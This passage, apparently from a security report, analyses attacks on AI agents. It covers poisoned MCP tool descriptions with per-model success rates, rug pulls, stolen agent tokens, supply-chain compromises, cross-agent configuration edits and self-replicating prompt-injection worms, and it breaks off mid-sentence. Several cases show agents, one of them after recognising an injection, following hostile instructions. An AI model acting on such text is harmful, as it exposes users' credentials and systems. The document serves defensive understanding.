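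*A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack in which the agent has to call the hostile tool, so it is poisoning without shadowing. The attacker first optimises the tool's name and description so that the agent chooses it over competing tools, then optimises its output to misdirect the agent. The test tasks came from a benchmark with 70 servers and 527 tools. On GLM-4.6, the model used to develop the attacks, agents called the hostile tool in 93.6% of tasks on average. The attacks fully succeeded in 74.4%, averaged over three goals: stealing data, making unauthorised changes to files and derailing the agent's reasoning.

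When the researchers used the same tools on four other models without further optimisation, average success fell to 24.5%. GPT-5 still called the hostile tool in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of tasks, but the attacker never stole data or altered files, and the attack derailed the reasoning in 22.0%. Getting an agent to choose a tool is therefore much easier than getting it to do harm afterwards. The GPT-5 result doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by optimising against that model directly.

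### The July 2026 measurements

Shaikh and Montaruli's study, written for a security workshop in November 2026, is the best guide to the current situation. They tested 18 models, including several then-new ones, on 22–24 July 2026. Each agent received a harmless user request and had a trusted server with five tools for files and web requests, a hostile server, and a folder containing a planted secret. The researchers combined every model with every framework and attack scenario, for 9,720 combinations, and actually executed the agents' tool calls. A separate web server stood in for the attacker's machine and recorded everything it received.

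Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict, but the average hides very large differences between models:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

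Anthropic's newer models were far more resistant to poisoned descriptions than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model was about twice as susceptible as its predecessor. Wang and colleagues had found that more capable models were often more susceptible because they follow instructions better, but that is no longer a safe generalisation. Shaikh and Montaruli think the difference between companies' models lies mainly in how much each company invests in safety training, which is plausible, but they couldn't measure that investment. Some models now refuse often, and Opus 4.8 did so explicitly 223 times in 530 runs, citing the poisoned description. In four of Sonnet 5's ten failures, however, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the attacker's call anyway.

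The choice of framework mattered less. Nine of the twelve set-ups had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none inspected the descriptions it passed to the model. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because its software rarely completed the outgoing call, although the models still generated it. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as program code, had the highest rate, 34.4%.

The researchers sent five reports of their findings to the organisations behind four projects, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's developer kit replied that the host's review of tool calls is the protection against rug pulls. LangChain's maintainers said their library is meant to pass on a server's information unchanged, and Microsoft said the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. Each position is defensible for a single component, but together they leave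 the user relying on the approval prompt. The WhatsApp demonstration got past that prompt with a row of spaces.

The planted secret reached the attacker's machine in 255 of the 2,113 successful runs, or about 3% of all runs with a verdict. Another 487 contacted the machine without delivering the secret. The 3% figure understates the danger. In 1,067 of the remaining successes, the agent called one of the hostile server's own tools, which recorded the call and sent nothing further. A real attacker would control that server and could keep whatever the agent passed to it.

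Among those 1,067 cases, about half the successes were not shadowing in the strict sense, because the agent called a hostile tool. The study's "semantic shadowing" category had a success rate of 13.9%, but its 208 runs are about what a single scenario would produce across all models and frameworks, which is too little evidence for a general rate of shadowing.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

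| Study | What it tested | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, MCPTox | 20 model configurations, 45 servers | The model generates the harmful call to a trusted tool | 36.5% on average |
| Li and colleagues, MCP-ITP | 12 model configurations, part of MCPTox | The model generates a call to the trusted tool the attacker chose | 7.4% to 84.2% |
| Li and colleagues, A2M | 5 models, 70 servers | The agent fully achieves the attacker's goal, as judged by another model | 74.4% on GLM-4.6, 24.5% on the other four |
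| Shaikh and Montaruli | 18 models, 12 set-ups, 2 servers | The agent sends out a harmful call, or the attacker's machine receives contact | 22.9% overall |

The studies differ in how they treat an agent's call to the hostile tool. MCPTox counts the attack as a failure if the agent makes that call, because the attack wasn't stealthy. In A2M the call is a necessary first step, and in the July 2026 study it can be a success by itself.

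The success rate of attacks on DeepSeek-R1 depended heavily on the set-up. It was more than 60% in MCPTox and 66.7% in MCP-ITP, but only 3.6% in the July 2026 study. The model may have resisted that study's particular attack texts, or it may have handled tools poorly in that environment. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often each agent completed its task without an attack, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

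The low rates for the newest Claude models also need to be interpreted with care. They come from 45 fixed scenarios based largely on published techniques, and the researchers acknowledge that the models' training data may have included similar attacks. MCP-ITP and A2M show that optimised texts can succeed much more often than fixed ones, but neither team tested them on the models that did best in July 2026. A determined attacker would probably succeed more than 0.4% of the time, though nobody has measured how much more.

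### What attackers have used so far

Shadowing in the strict sense has so far appeared only in demonstrations and tests. The documented attacks instead used poisoned descriptions to make agents look for credentials. The SANDWORM_MODE malware planted tools with such descriptions, and a campaign in August 2026 combined a poisoned description with a rug pull.

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), written for the firm Pillar Security, describes the August campaign. The attacker ran an MCP server that offered to format and summarise text. The server behaved normally for each client's first three tool calls, then supplied new tool descriptions and prompt templates with instructions for the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history, and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who tried the server once or twice would have seen nothing wrong. Pillar's researchers confirmed the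 change by sending harmless requests to the live server and comparing its responses with the public source code.

Fogel describes part of the altered text as "cross-tool", and a text formatter can't read key files by itself, so the attacker was probably relying on the agent's other tools to read them. That comes close to shadowing, but Fogel doesn't describe any rule that altered a call the user had requested, as happened when the recipient was changed in the WhatsApp demonstration.

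One GitHub account tried to spread the server by submitting 23 pull requests to unrelated projects within 74 minutes on 10 August. Most would have added the server to a project's MCP configuration. When Pillar reviewed them, the projects had closed 19, four were still open, and none had been merged through GitHub. The campaign is an observed attempt to use poisoned descriptions, but Fogel names no victim and reports no case in which an agent followed the instructions.

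## How are an agent's tokens stolen, and why do they stay useful?

In the August campaign, the attacker used text to make agents search for SSH keys and cloud credentials. Hostile packages collect the same things because a working token gives the attacker access to the account. The attacker can use the token from their own computer, even after the victim removes the package or the poisoned description.

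### Where an agent's credentials are

An agent needs credentials for the model provider, for each service its tools use, and often for the cloud platform or CI system it runs on. They end up in five main places:

| Place | Typical contents | What an attacker can open with them |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Keys and tokens that a program receives when it starts | The model provider, code host, registry or cloud account that issued each one |
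| Configuration files | Keys in project settings, tokens in the settings of agents and package managers | The same services, and sometimes the list of servers the agent connects to |
| Local credential stores | Saved logins for cloud, Git and Docker accounts | Whatever the user can do from the command line |
| Memory of CI jobs, and token services on cloud machines | Tokens that the platform issues while a job or program runs | Publishing rights and cloud resources |
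| Hosted tool servers | A provider token for each connected user | The accounts of many users at once |

Under MCP's authorization specification, local servers should take their credentials from the environment, so the mail token in the earlier example would probably be in an environment variable of the mail server's process. On Linux, another program running under the same user can usually read that variable.

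Many developer tools also save logins in ordinary files. Any program running as the user can open these files without a password, whereas the fake OpenClaw installer needed one for the Keychain.

### What the different tokens allow

OAuth is the standard that lets an application use an account without learning its password. When the developer connects the mail server, the mail provider displays a consent page listing the requested permissions, such as reading and sending mail. If the developer agrees, the provider issues an access token with those permissions. Access tokens usually expire, so the provider may also issue a refresh token, which the application exchanges for a new access token without asking the developer again. A thief with only the access token can use the mailbox until that token expires, but a thief with the refresh token may be able to keep renewing their access until someone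 revokes it.

OpenID Connect (OIDC) extends OAuth with identity tokens, which are signed statements about who or what is making a request. For example, GitHub can sign a statement that a job is running the release workflow of a particular repository. If the maintainers have registered that workflow with npm as a trusted publisher, npm accepts the statement and issues a short-lived publishing token. The project then doesn't need a permanent npm token that someone could copy. But hostile code running inside the job may be able to get the same statement.

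Many tokens also name an audience, the service that is supposed to accept them. In audience binding, the issuer puts this name in the token and the receiving service checks it. A mail server should then reject a token issued for a calendar server, even if the same company runs both.

Token passthrough undermines this check. Suppose the calendar server accepts any token the client presents and forwards it to the calendar provider without checking the audience. An attacker could then present a token stolen from an unrelated application, and the server would forward that too. The provider's logs may also show the wrong application as the source of the request.

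A tool server can be a confused deputy, just as a model can. Suppose a company's MCP server connects all its users to the mail provider as one registered application, and a developer has approved that application. An attacker registers their own client with the MCP server and sends the developer a link. When the developer opens it, the provider skips the consent page because the application is already approved, and the MCP server sends the resulting authorisation code to the attacker's address. The attacker can exchange the code for access that the developer never agreed to give them.

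The June 2025 revision of MCP's authorization specification has a rule for each of these problems. A client must name the intended server when it requests a token. A server must reject tokens that weren't issued for it. To call another service, it must obtain a separate token instead of forwarding the client's. A server that connects its users through one shared application must get the user's consent for each newly registered client.

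These rules cover remote servers that use MCP's authorisation scheme, which is optional. They limit where a stolen token works, but a thief who presents the token to the service it was issued for will pass the audience check.

### agent-framework: copying secrets and requesting new tokens

An attacker can copy a stored secret, intercept a token while the agent is using it, or make the compromised machine request a new one. Malware in Microsoft's Agent Framework, an open-source toolkit for building agents, tried to copy stored secrets and request new tokens.

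*Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), written for the security firm Wiz, traces the attack on Microsoft's Agent Framework. On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of the official PyPI package, 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC and 1.26.2 at 21:08. Both added a file that Python runs whenever it starts in an environment where the package is installed, so the malware ran even if the user's program never loaded Agent Framework. The framework still worked normally.

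The malware copied environment variables whose names suggested a secret, including those for OpenAI and GitHub. It also searched the environments of up to 300 other processes and read up to 60 credential files, or 80 in the second version. The files included saved logins for Azure, Git, Docker, npm and Hugging Face.

The malware then tried to obtain tokens that weren't stored anywhere. A machine on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, can have a managed identity, which lets programs on it request access tokens from a local service. Developers then don't have to store a password, but the service can't distinguish their program from malware on the same machine. The malware requested tokens for twelve Azure resources, including file storage and Key Vault, where companies keep other secrets. Azure issues a separate token for each audience, so a storage token can't open Key Vault, but this only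 required the attacker to make a few more requests.

The second version also requested OIDC tokens from GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. If a company has set up Azure to trust a workflow, an attacker can exchange that workflow's identity token for access to Azure.

According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*, the firm StepSecurity cautioned that the code only attempts these requests and that nobody has confirmed that any tokens were issued. A machine with no managed identity would not have yielded a token, and neither would a workflow without permission to request identity tokens.

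The evidence is better for the stolen data as a whole. The malware sent everything to an address on a free public service for inspecting web requests, and Read confirmed that the address captured at most 50 requests. This doesn't establish the number of victims, because one machine could send several requests by starting Python several times, and some requests may have come from researchers testing the package. But any of them could contain working credentials.

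TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates about 150 downloads of the compromised package, based on its average of 287 an hour. That matches the 31 minutes the first compromised version was available. Adding the second version's eight minutes would raise the estimate to nearly 190. Both estimates are rough because the average includes downloads of older versions, but they are a much better guide to exposure than the package's nearly 200,000 monthly downloads.

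None of these accounts explains how the attacker got publishing rights. Read found no matching release in Microsoft's repository, and version 1.26.1 lacked the source archive that normally accompanies a release, so the attacker probably uploaded it directly to PyPI. A second version appeared after PyPI had quarantined the first, which suggests that blocking one release did not remove the attacker's access. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that Microsoft closed the source repository as a precaution and in late November still couldn't say when it would reopen.

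### Mitiga's demonstration: intercepting a token in use

Copying captures the credentials that exist at one moment. An attacker who controls the connection between an agent and a server can also capture later ones. Mitiga's *Stealing MCP Tokens in Claude Code* (2026) demonstrates this with Anthropic's coding agent and the MCP server for Atlassian, whose products Jira and Confluence hold many companies' tickets and internal documents. The attack goes as follows:

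1. The victim installs a hostile npm package. Its install script edits Claude Code's settings file so that folders where developers often keep projects count as trusted.
2. The victim clones a repository into one of those folders. The repository contains a hook, a command that Claude Code runs when a session starts. Claude Code doesn't ask for approval because the folder already counts as trusted.
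3. The hook replaces the Atlassian server's address in the settings with the address of a proxy that the attacker controls.
4. When Claude Code next connects or refreshes its login, the token passes through the proxy. The proxy forwards the traffic to Atlassian, so the connection works as usual.
5. The hook runs again at every start. If the victim has corrected the address, the hook changes it back.

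According to Mitiga, Claude Code kept the tokens in plain text in the same settings file, so the install script could have just copied them. Intercepting them is more useful to the attacker when the victim suspects a theft and replaces the token, because the new token also passes through the proxy. Replacing the token works only after the victim has removed the hook and corrected the address.

Atlassian would have little chance of spotting the theft, because the token belongs to a real user with an active session. The requests can also look normal. When Mitiga's researchers had Claude use the captured token to look up Jira tasks, Atlassian's audit log recorded an address belonging to Anthropic. A company whose employees use Claude Code would expect to see such entries.

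According to Mitiga, the stolen token carries the permissions that one MCP server requested when the user connected it. To reach the user's other services, an attacker would have to redirect those connections too, which is possible for someone who can edit the settings file. SecurityWeek overstates what one token does when it compares the token to a master key for every tool connected to Claude Code.

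Mitiga reported the attack on 10 April 2026. Two days later, Anthropic classified it as out of scope because the user first has to give consent. Mitiga accepts that this is defensible, since an attacker who can already run code on a machine has many other options. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), an earlier report from the security firm Check Point, found that hostile project settings could run commands and steal a user's Anthropic API key when the user cloned and opened an untrusted repository. Anthropic worked with Check Point on those flaws, which have entries in the public vulnerability catalogue. The difference in scope is that opening the project gave the attacker their first access in Check Point's case, whereas Mitiga's attacker already had it from the npm package.

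Anthropic's distinction makes sense for deciding what counts as a flaw in Claude Code, but it is less reassuring to users because so many hostile packages have reached developers' machines. An ordinary credential-stealing package collects what it can find during installation, while Mitiga's attack uses the installation to keep collecting tokens afterward.

### TanStack: publishing rights from inside the build

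In May 2026 an attacker published hostile packages through a project's own release system, without stealing an npm token. TanStack maintains widely used JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the attacker published 84 hostile versions of 42 of its packages. TanStack's *Postmortem* reconstructs the steps:

1. The attacker made a copy of one of TanStack's repositories, added hostile code and opened a pull request. A workflow that measured the size of proposed changes built the code automatically, before any maintainer had approved it.
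2. During that build, the hostile code altered the cache, a store of downloaded packages that later jobs reuse. The attacker then removed the changes from the pull request and closed it, but the altered cache remained.
3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated change, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the altered cache and ran the attacker's program.
4. The program obtained an OIDC identity token for the job and used it to publish directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed.

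The developer who wrote the size-measuring workflow foresaw part of the danger and gave the job read-only permissions. But those permissions don't control writes to the cache, which the job shared with the release workflow.

TanStack gives two different accounts of how the program got the identity token. In the timeline, the program uses the workflow's permission to request a new token. In the analysis of causes, it reads an existing token from the memory of the process running the job. Either way, the attacker only needed to run code inside a job that was allowed to publish.

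Accounts also differ somewhat on the trust settings. The Hacker News quotes Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs as saying that TanStack had told npm to trust the whole repository instead of one branch and workflow file. That would be an unnecessary risk, but a narrower setting might not have prevented this attack. TanStack's timeline attributes both batches of releases to runs of the genuine release workflow on the main branch, which a narrower setting would still have trusted. *CVE-2026-45321*, in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), likewise says that the attacker used the legitimate trust relationship and did not modify the publishing workflow.

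The malicious TanStack releases carried valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built, because they came from the project's release system. They would have passed the check that helped Socket recognise the hijacked MemTensor releases, which lacked a source record.

The packages installed a credential stealer from the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, which The Hacker News links to a group called TeamPCP. The stealer collected credentials for cloud platforms, GitHub, npm and SSH, then published infected versions of other packages the victim maintained. It also added hooks to Claude Code and the editor VS Code so that it ran whenever either one started, and installed a separate program that watched for new GitHub tokens.

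The campaign affected packages from Mistral AI, UiPath and Guardrails AI, among others. OX Security counted more than 170 affected packages and at least 400 GitHub repositories that the attackers had created with stolen credentials. In the same month, Microsoft (2026) found that an attacker had used a maintainer's compromised account to publish malicious versions of popular charting packages from the @antv family.

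### Why a token outlives the package that took it

Uninstalling a hostile package removes its code from the machine, but the service that issued a token will keep accepting the attacker's copy until the token expires or someone revokes it.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, had its private source code stolen this way. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), hostile TanStack code ran on the company's build machines at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, about a minute after the first release. Grafana's staff replaced the credentials they believed had leaked but missed one. Sixty hours later, an attacker used it to change one of the company's repositories, and that afternoon they began copying the others. The company learned of the theft on 16 May, after the attacker published a ransom demand.

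Grafana's staff responded promptly, and their mistake is easy to make. A build machine can hold dozens of credentials that different teams created for different services, and the attacker needs only one that still works. Grafana has since moved to short-lived tokens with narrower permissions.

StepSecurity warned users of agent-framework that replacing stored secrets doesn't cancel identity tokens already issued. If a build system can request cloud tokens and the attacker still has code on it, they can also get new tokens after every password and key has changed. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that such a system "is itself a credential". ETN reports that Microsoft advised affected developers to rebuild their environments as well as renew their credentials.

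Malware can make revoking a token dangerous. The Mini Shai-Hulud stealer created its own token and checked every minute whether it still worked. If the developer revoked that token, the malware tried to delete everything in their home folder, so it is safer to remove the malware first.

The same account can also reappear in a later attack. In May 2026 an attacker used a contributor's credentials to publish a hostile version of durabletask, another Microsoft Python package. StepSecurity found that the same account was involved in a second incident in early June. Some of the original access may have survived, or the attacker may have stolen new credentials from the same person. Read has not linked either incident to agent-framework.

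Some credentials are valuable to thieves even if they don't give access to private data. Anyone with a model provider's API key can run models at the owner's expense, and the owner may notice only when usage or the bill rises.

A short token lifetime gives a thief less time, but malware can act immediately. *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*, IT-Administrator's report on agent-framework, makes this point about CI tokens. In the TanStack attack, both batches of hostile releases went out while the jobs that supplied the identity tokens were still running, so even a ten-minute lifetime might not have prevented them. The releases then collected longer-lived credentials from the people who installed them. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, an attacker used some of those credentials a week later to publish a hostile editor extension.

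## How do attackers spread from one agent to other systems?

An attacker used one token that still worked to get from Grafana's build machines into its private repositories. This is lateral movement with a stolen credential. Security writers also use the term when an attacker changes settings that a second agent or editor will load, and when one agent writes hostile text that misdirects another. Each mechanism crosses a different boundary and requires the attacker to start with something different.

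| Mechanism | Boundary it crosses | What the attacker must already have | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Between accounts, services or companies | A working token, but no access to an agent | Observed repeatedly |
| Changed configuration | Between programs that share a computer or a repository | A way to write to a file that another program loads | Observed where malware or an intruder writes the file, demonstrated where a hijacked agent does |
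| Hostile text | Between one agent's context and another's | Control over what one agent writes, and a channel that the other agent reads | Mainly demonstrations and tests |

### TeamPCP: from a security scanner to other projects

In March 2026 TeamPCP, the group that The Hacker News links to the later TanStack attack, spread from a security scanner to a series of other software projects in eight days. The scanner, Aqua Security's open-source Trivy, checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many companies run it automatically in their CI systems, where it may share an environment with publishing credentials, so hostile code in Trivy could collect credentials from many companies at once.

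*TeamPCP Strikes Again* (Raj and Misal, 2026) reports that the attack began on 28 February, when the attacker exploited a workflow that ran on outsiders' pull requests and stole a GitHub access token. Aqua's clean-up left some access in place, and on 19 March the attacker used it to release a hostile version of Aqua's scanner, Trivy. The attacker also changed 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub Action, which runs the scanner inside GitHub's CI service. Maintainers can move a tag to different code, so a company whose workflow named an old, trusted version received the hostile one.

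Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes how the malicious action searched the CI job's memory and files for credentials and sent them to the attacker. If it couldn't reach the attacker's server, it used the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository and put the stolen data there.

The credentials that opened each project are known with different degrees of certainty:

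| Date in 2026 | Target | Credential the attacker used | How firm the link is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Trivy | Access left over from the February theft | Several investigators agree, but not on whether it was the same token |
| 20 March | At least 45 npm packages | npm tokens from compromised environments | Investigators' assessment |
| 23 March | Checkmarx's KICS | GitHub credentials stolen through Trivy | First "likely", later stated as fact by Checkmarx |
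| 24 March | LiteLLM | PyPI credentials that Trivy could read in LiteLLM's CI system | LiteLLM's "present understanding" |
| 27 March | Telnyx | A PyPI token of uncertain origin | Inferred, with two competing explanations |

For the first link in the attack chain, Akamai (2026) reports that the attacker used the token stolen in February. Microsoft refers more generally to access from a prior incident that was "not fully remediated".

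A worm automated the npm step. It took npm tokens from compromised environments, looked up which packages each token could publish, and released malicious versions of them, so the attacker didn't have to choose each new target by hand.

KICS is a scanner from the security company Checkmarx that checks the configuration files of cloud systems. According to Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised*, the attacker hijacked 35 of the KICS GitHub Action's tags between 12:58 and 16:50 UTC on 23 March. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, found that the attacker had also compromised all 91 tags of a second Checkmarx action, more than the company's first advisory had suggested.

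After some of its stolen data appeared online on 25 April, Checkmarx (2026) called Trivy the "likely vector" for the theft of its credentials. In its June summary, Checkmarx dropped the word "likely" and dated the intrusion to 19 March, the day of the malicious Trivy release. The summary doesn't include evidence for the firmer claim, and Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, was already helping with the investigation when Checkmarx wrote the earlier update. If the date is right, the attacker had access for four days before using it to publish anything.

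The access also lasted well beyond March. An intruder copied data from Checkmarx's repositories on 30 March and used cached credentials to publish more malicious releases on 22 April. On 9 May someone released a malicious version of the company's plugin for Jenkins, another CI system, which Checkmarx attributes to access obtained in March. Sophos' *Supply chain attacks hit Checkmarx and Bitwarden developer tools* advises victims of the April releases to assume that the attacker has any Claude, Cursor or MCP configuration files from the affected machine.

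### LiteLLM and Telnyx: where the sequence becomes uncertain

LiteLLM is a library and proxy that passes an application's requests to different model providers, so a machine that runs it may hold API keys for several of them. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain how the attacker probably got LiteLLM's publishing credentials. LiteLLM's CI system fetched the Trivy scanner without pinning its version, and every build step shared one environment, which contained permanent credentials for PyPI. When the compromised version of Trivy ran, it could read those credentials.

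In that account, the attacker could move directly from Trivy to LiteLLM without any credential from KICS, even though they had hijacked KICS the day before. The KICS and LiteLLM attacks do share infrastructure, since the LiteLLM malware fetched further programs from a domain that imitated Checkmarx's. But by the victims' own accounts, Trivy probably supplied the credentials for both, so it is misleading to present the three attacks as a sequence in which each victim's credentials opened the next. Datadog Security Labs describes each stage as reusing "access or tradecraft" from the one before, which is consistent with this.

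The attacker published the first hostile LiteLLM version at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and a second soon afterwards. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. Dholakia and Jaff say that the packages were live for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is better because PyPI runs the registry. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically.

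The malware could also spread without another package release. Some victims ran LiteLLM in Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. If the malware found a suitable Kubernetes token, it could start highly privileged containers in the cluster. Datadog Security Labs says this turns the compromise of one package into the compromise of a cluster.

Telnyx sells telephone and messaging services, and its Python package lets other companies' software use them. On 27 March the attacker uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI. The first failed because of a one-letter typo, and the attacker replaced it sixteen minutes later. Neither version had a matching release on GitHub. Raj and Misal conclude that the attacker used a stolen PyPI token.

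The token's source is less clear. Raj and Misal think it was most likely LiteLLM. Its malware copied credentials from machines that loaded the package, so the attacker needed only one developer or build system with both LiteLLM and the Telnyx token. They add that sorting through the stolen data would take about three days. But credentials stolen through Trivy eight days earlier are an equally plausible source, and PyPI attributes both the LiteLLM and Telnyx releases to a token exposed through Trivy.

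Trend Micro could not determine the source. It cites the Telnyx project's advisory, which reported no sign that a workflow had exposed credentials. This counts slightly against the Trivy explanation, since Trivy normally runs in such workflows, but a workflow can leak a token without an obvious trace. Telnyx (2026) was still investigating when it published its notice.

The evidence about who did it is much stronger. The malware in both packages encrypted stolen data with the same public key, so only someone with the matching private key can read it. Another group could have copied the public key to frame TeamPCP, but it would have been unable to read the data it stole. The shared key links the two attacks to the same group, but it doesn't show how that group got the Telnyx token, which it could have obtained through either project or somewhere else.

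### UNC6426: from a developer's token to a cloud account

The TeamPCP campaign spread from project to project. Another attack shows how far someone can get inside a single company. UNC6426 is Google's label for a group it has not identified. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) reconstructs the attack from an investigation by Mandiant:

1. On 24 August 2025, an unknown group added a credential-stealing program to Nx, a popular npm tool for building software.
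2. An employee at the victim company opened a code editor with an Nx plugin. The plugin updated itself and ran the program, which copied the employee's GitHub token and uploaded it to a public GitHub repository. Later that day, the unknown group used the token to enter the company's GitHub environment.
3. Two days after the initial compromise, UNC6426 began searching that environment with a tool that extracts secrets from CI systems. It obtained the credentials of a service account, an account meant for software instead of a person.
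4. On the third day, UNC6426 used the service account to get temporary credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform. AWS issued them because the company had set it up to trust identity tokens from its GitHub workflows.
5. The temporary credentials belonged to a deployment role with excessive permissions. UNC6426 used the role to create another one with full administrator rights, less than 72 hours after the first theft.
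6. With those rights, it read files in cloud storage, destroyed production servers and databases, and decrypted application keys. It also made the company's internal GitHub repositories public.

The company noticed the activity on the third day and quickly removed the attacker's access. Google does not name the company and gives the timing only relative to the initial compromise.

At each step, UNC6426 exchanged one credential for a more powerful one. The employee's machine didn't have to contain an AWS password because the trust between GitHub and AWS replaces a permanent key, as in npm's trusted publishing. Control of a GitHub service account was therefore enough to enter the production cloud, where the AWS role's permissions allowed the attacker's remaining actions.

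Google attributes the first use of the token to the unknown group and the later steps to UNC6426. The malware had put the token in a public repository, so UNC6426 may have found it there. A company responding to such a theft can't assume that only the original thief has the token.

The AI agent played a small part in this attack. The malware used a language-model tool already on the employee's machine to list files that might contain settings or credentials. According to Google's detailed account, the move into AWS relied on a conventional attack tool and excessive permissions. That account doesn't support the executive summary's claim that language models helped the attackers get from the developer's machine to full cloud administration.

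Attackers also rarely got in through a hostile package. In Mandiant's cloud investigations from the second half of 2025, software supply chain compromises accounted for 3% of cases, while stolen credentials and compromised relationships with outside providers accounted for 21% each. In one case involving an outside provider, a group called UNC6395 used OAuth tokens associated with Salesloft's Drift application to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. An attacker who takes tokens from a hosted MCP server could spread the same way.

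### Settings that another agent loads

An attacker can also spread without a token for the next system. Two coding agents on one computer usually run under the same user account, so the operating system doesn't stop either from editing the other's settings. In the demonstration mentioned earlier, Johann Rehberger used this to have GitHub Copilot alter Claude Code's configuration.

Rehberger had previously shown that a prompt injection could make Copilot edit its own settings and turn off the user's approval prompts. Willison notes that sensible agents now restrict changes to their own settings, but that running several agents together makes the attack possible again. An agent may still be able to freely change another agent's configuration even if it protects its own.

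Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, Rehberger's account of the attack, describes these steps:

1. A developer uses Copilot and Claude Code on the same project.
2. Copilot reads hostile text, perhaps in a file or web page. The text leads it to add a malicious server to Claude Code's MCP configuration. Copilot can also change the file that gives Claude Code its standing instructions.
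3. The next time the developer uses Claude Code, it loads the new entry and runs the attacker's command.
4. Claude Code can then change Copilot's configuration in return, giving the attacker a way back into the first agent.

The attacker needs only a way to get text in front of Copilot, provided Copilot can write the file without approval. If the attack succeeds, the attacker can run programs as the user, which exposes both Copilot's and Claude Code's tokens. The command runs only when the user opens Claude Code, perhaps long after Copilot read the hostile text, so the user has little reason to connect the two events.

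It's hard to say which product contains the flaw, because Copilot writes a file, as coding agents are supposed to, and Claude Code loads its own configuration. Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which decided the issue wasn't severe enough to fix immediately, though the company might look into better protections. *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, March 2026) describes separate experiments in which the same technique remained effective even as agents got better at protecting themselves. The technique therefore works beyond one version of Copilot, though both reports are demonstrations by researchers.

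### Miasma: settings that run when a project opens

Attackers have used configuration files in real attacks without hijacking an agent first. In the Miasma campaign, a wave of the Mini Shai-Hulud malware, they put the files in source-code repositories and waited for developers to open the projects.

SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, published in June 2026, examines a change to mantine-datatable, a JavaScript project. The attacker presented the change as a routine dependency update from GitHub's automation account. It added six files. One was a large program that decrypted and ran a credential stealer, and the other five only started that program. Including two more launchers from other repositories, the campaign used seven kinds of configuration file, for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code and three package managers.

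Some of the files run when the developer installs dependencies or runs tests, and others run when someone opens the folder or starts an agent session. Before running most of the second group, the program asks whether the user trusts the project, but it asks only once, and SafeDep says developers click through without reading. By the time the prompt appears, the developer has usually already decided to work on the project, and its name and owner are the ones they expected.

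The launchers are small and contain no malware, which makes them easy to overlook in a review. The main program is more suspicious, but at 4.3 megabytes it is too large for GitHub's code search to index. Someone looking for the malware on GitHub would therefore have to search for the launchers instead.

When an agent or editor runs the command directly, the attacker doesn't have to manipulate a model. Even a model that never follows poisoned tool descriptions gives no protection, because the command runs before the model can block it. In this respect, Miasma resembles an ordinary attack on developer tools more than it resembles Rehberger's demonstration.

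The attacker needed permission to change each repository. SafeDep's account of this one change doesn't establish where that permission came from, but the stealer collected GitHub credentials. The attacker could use a stolen token to write the configuration to another repository, then use that configuration to steal more tokens. SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories, but that isn't the number of compromised machines, because many people may have opened some of these projects and nobody may have opened others.

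### Text that carries an attack between agents

Hostile text can spread between agents that share neither a computer nor an account. The attacker gets one agent to include the text in something it writes, such as an email or a source file, which a second agent then reads. If the text also includes instructions for the second agent to pass it on, it can spread like a computer virus.

Morris II, which researchers built in 2024 and named after a 1988 internet worm, was an early demonstration of an attack spreading between AI agents. It targeted email assistants that store incoming mail and look up related messages when drafting a reply. The attacker sends an email containing instructions to the model, including one to repeat the whole text in its answer. When the assistant later retrieves the stored email to draft a reply, the model copies the text into the reply, and the recipient's assistant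 stores it in turn. The attacker can also include instructions for each assistant to add private information from the mailbox.

The attacker needs only the email address of someone with a suitable assistant, not a token or a flaw in the mail software. But for the worm to spread, the assistant must retrieve the hostile message, the model must copy the text accurately, and the reply must go out without anyone noticing the extra passage. The researchers ran the worm only in a test environment. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats such self-replication as a form of lateral movement and gives the example of an infected assistant that forwards the hostile text to all its user's contacts.

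Coding agents give such text more to work with because they can run programs. In 2025 Rehberger built a prototype called AgentHopper, which spreads through Git repositories. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* sets out the cycle:

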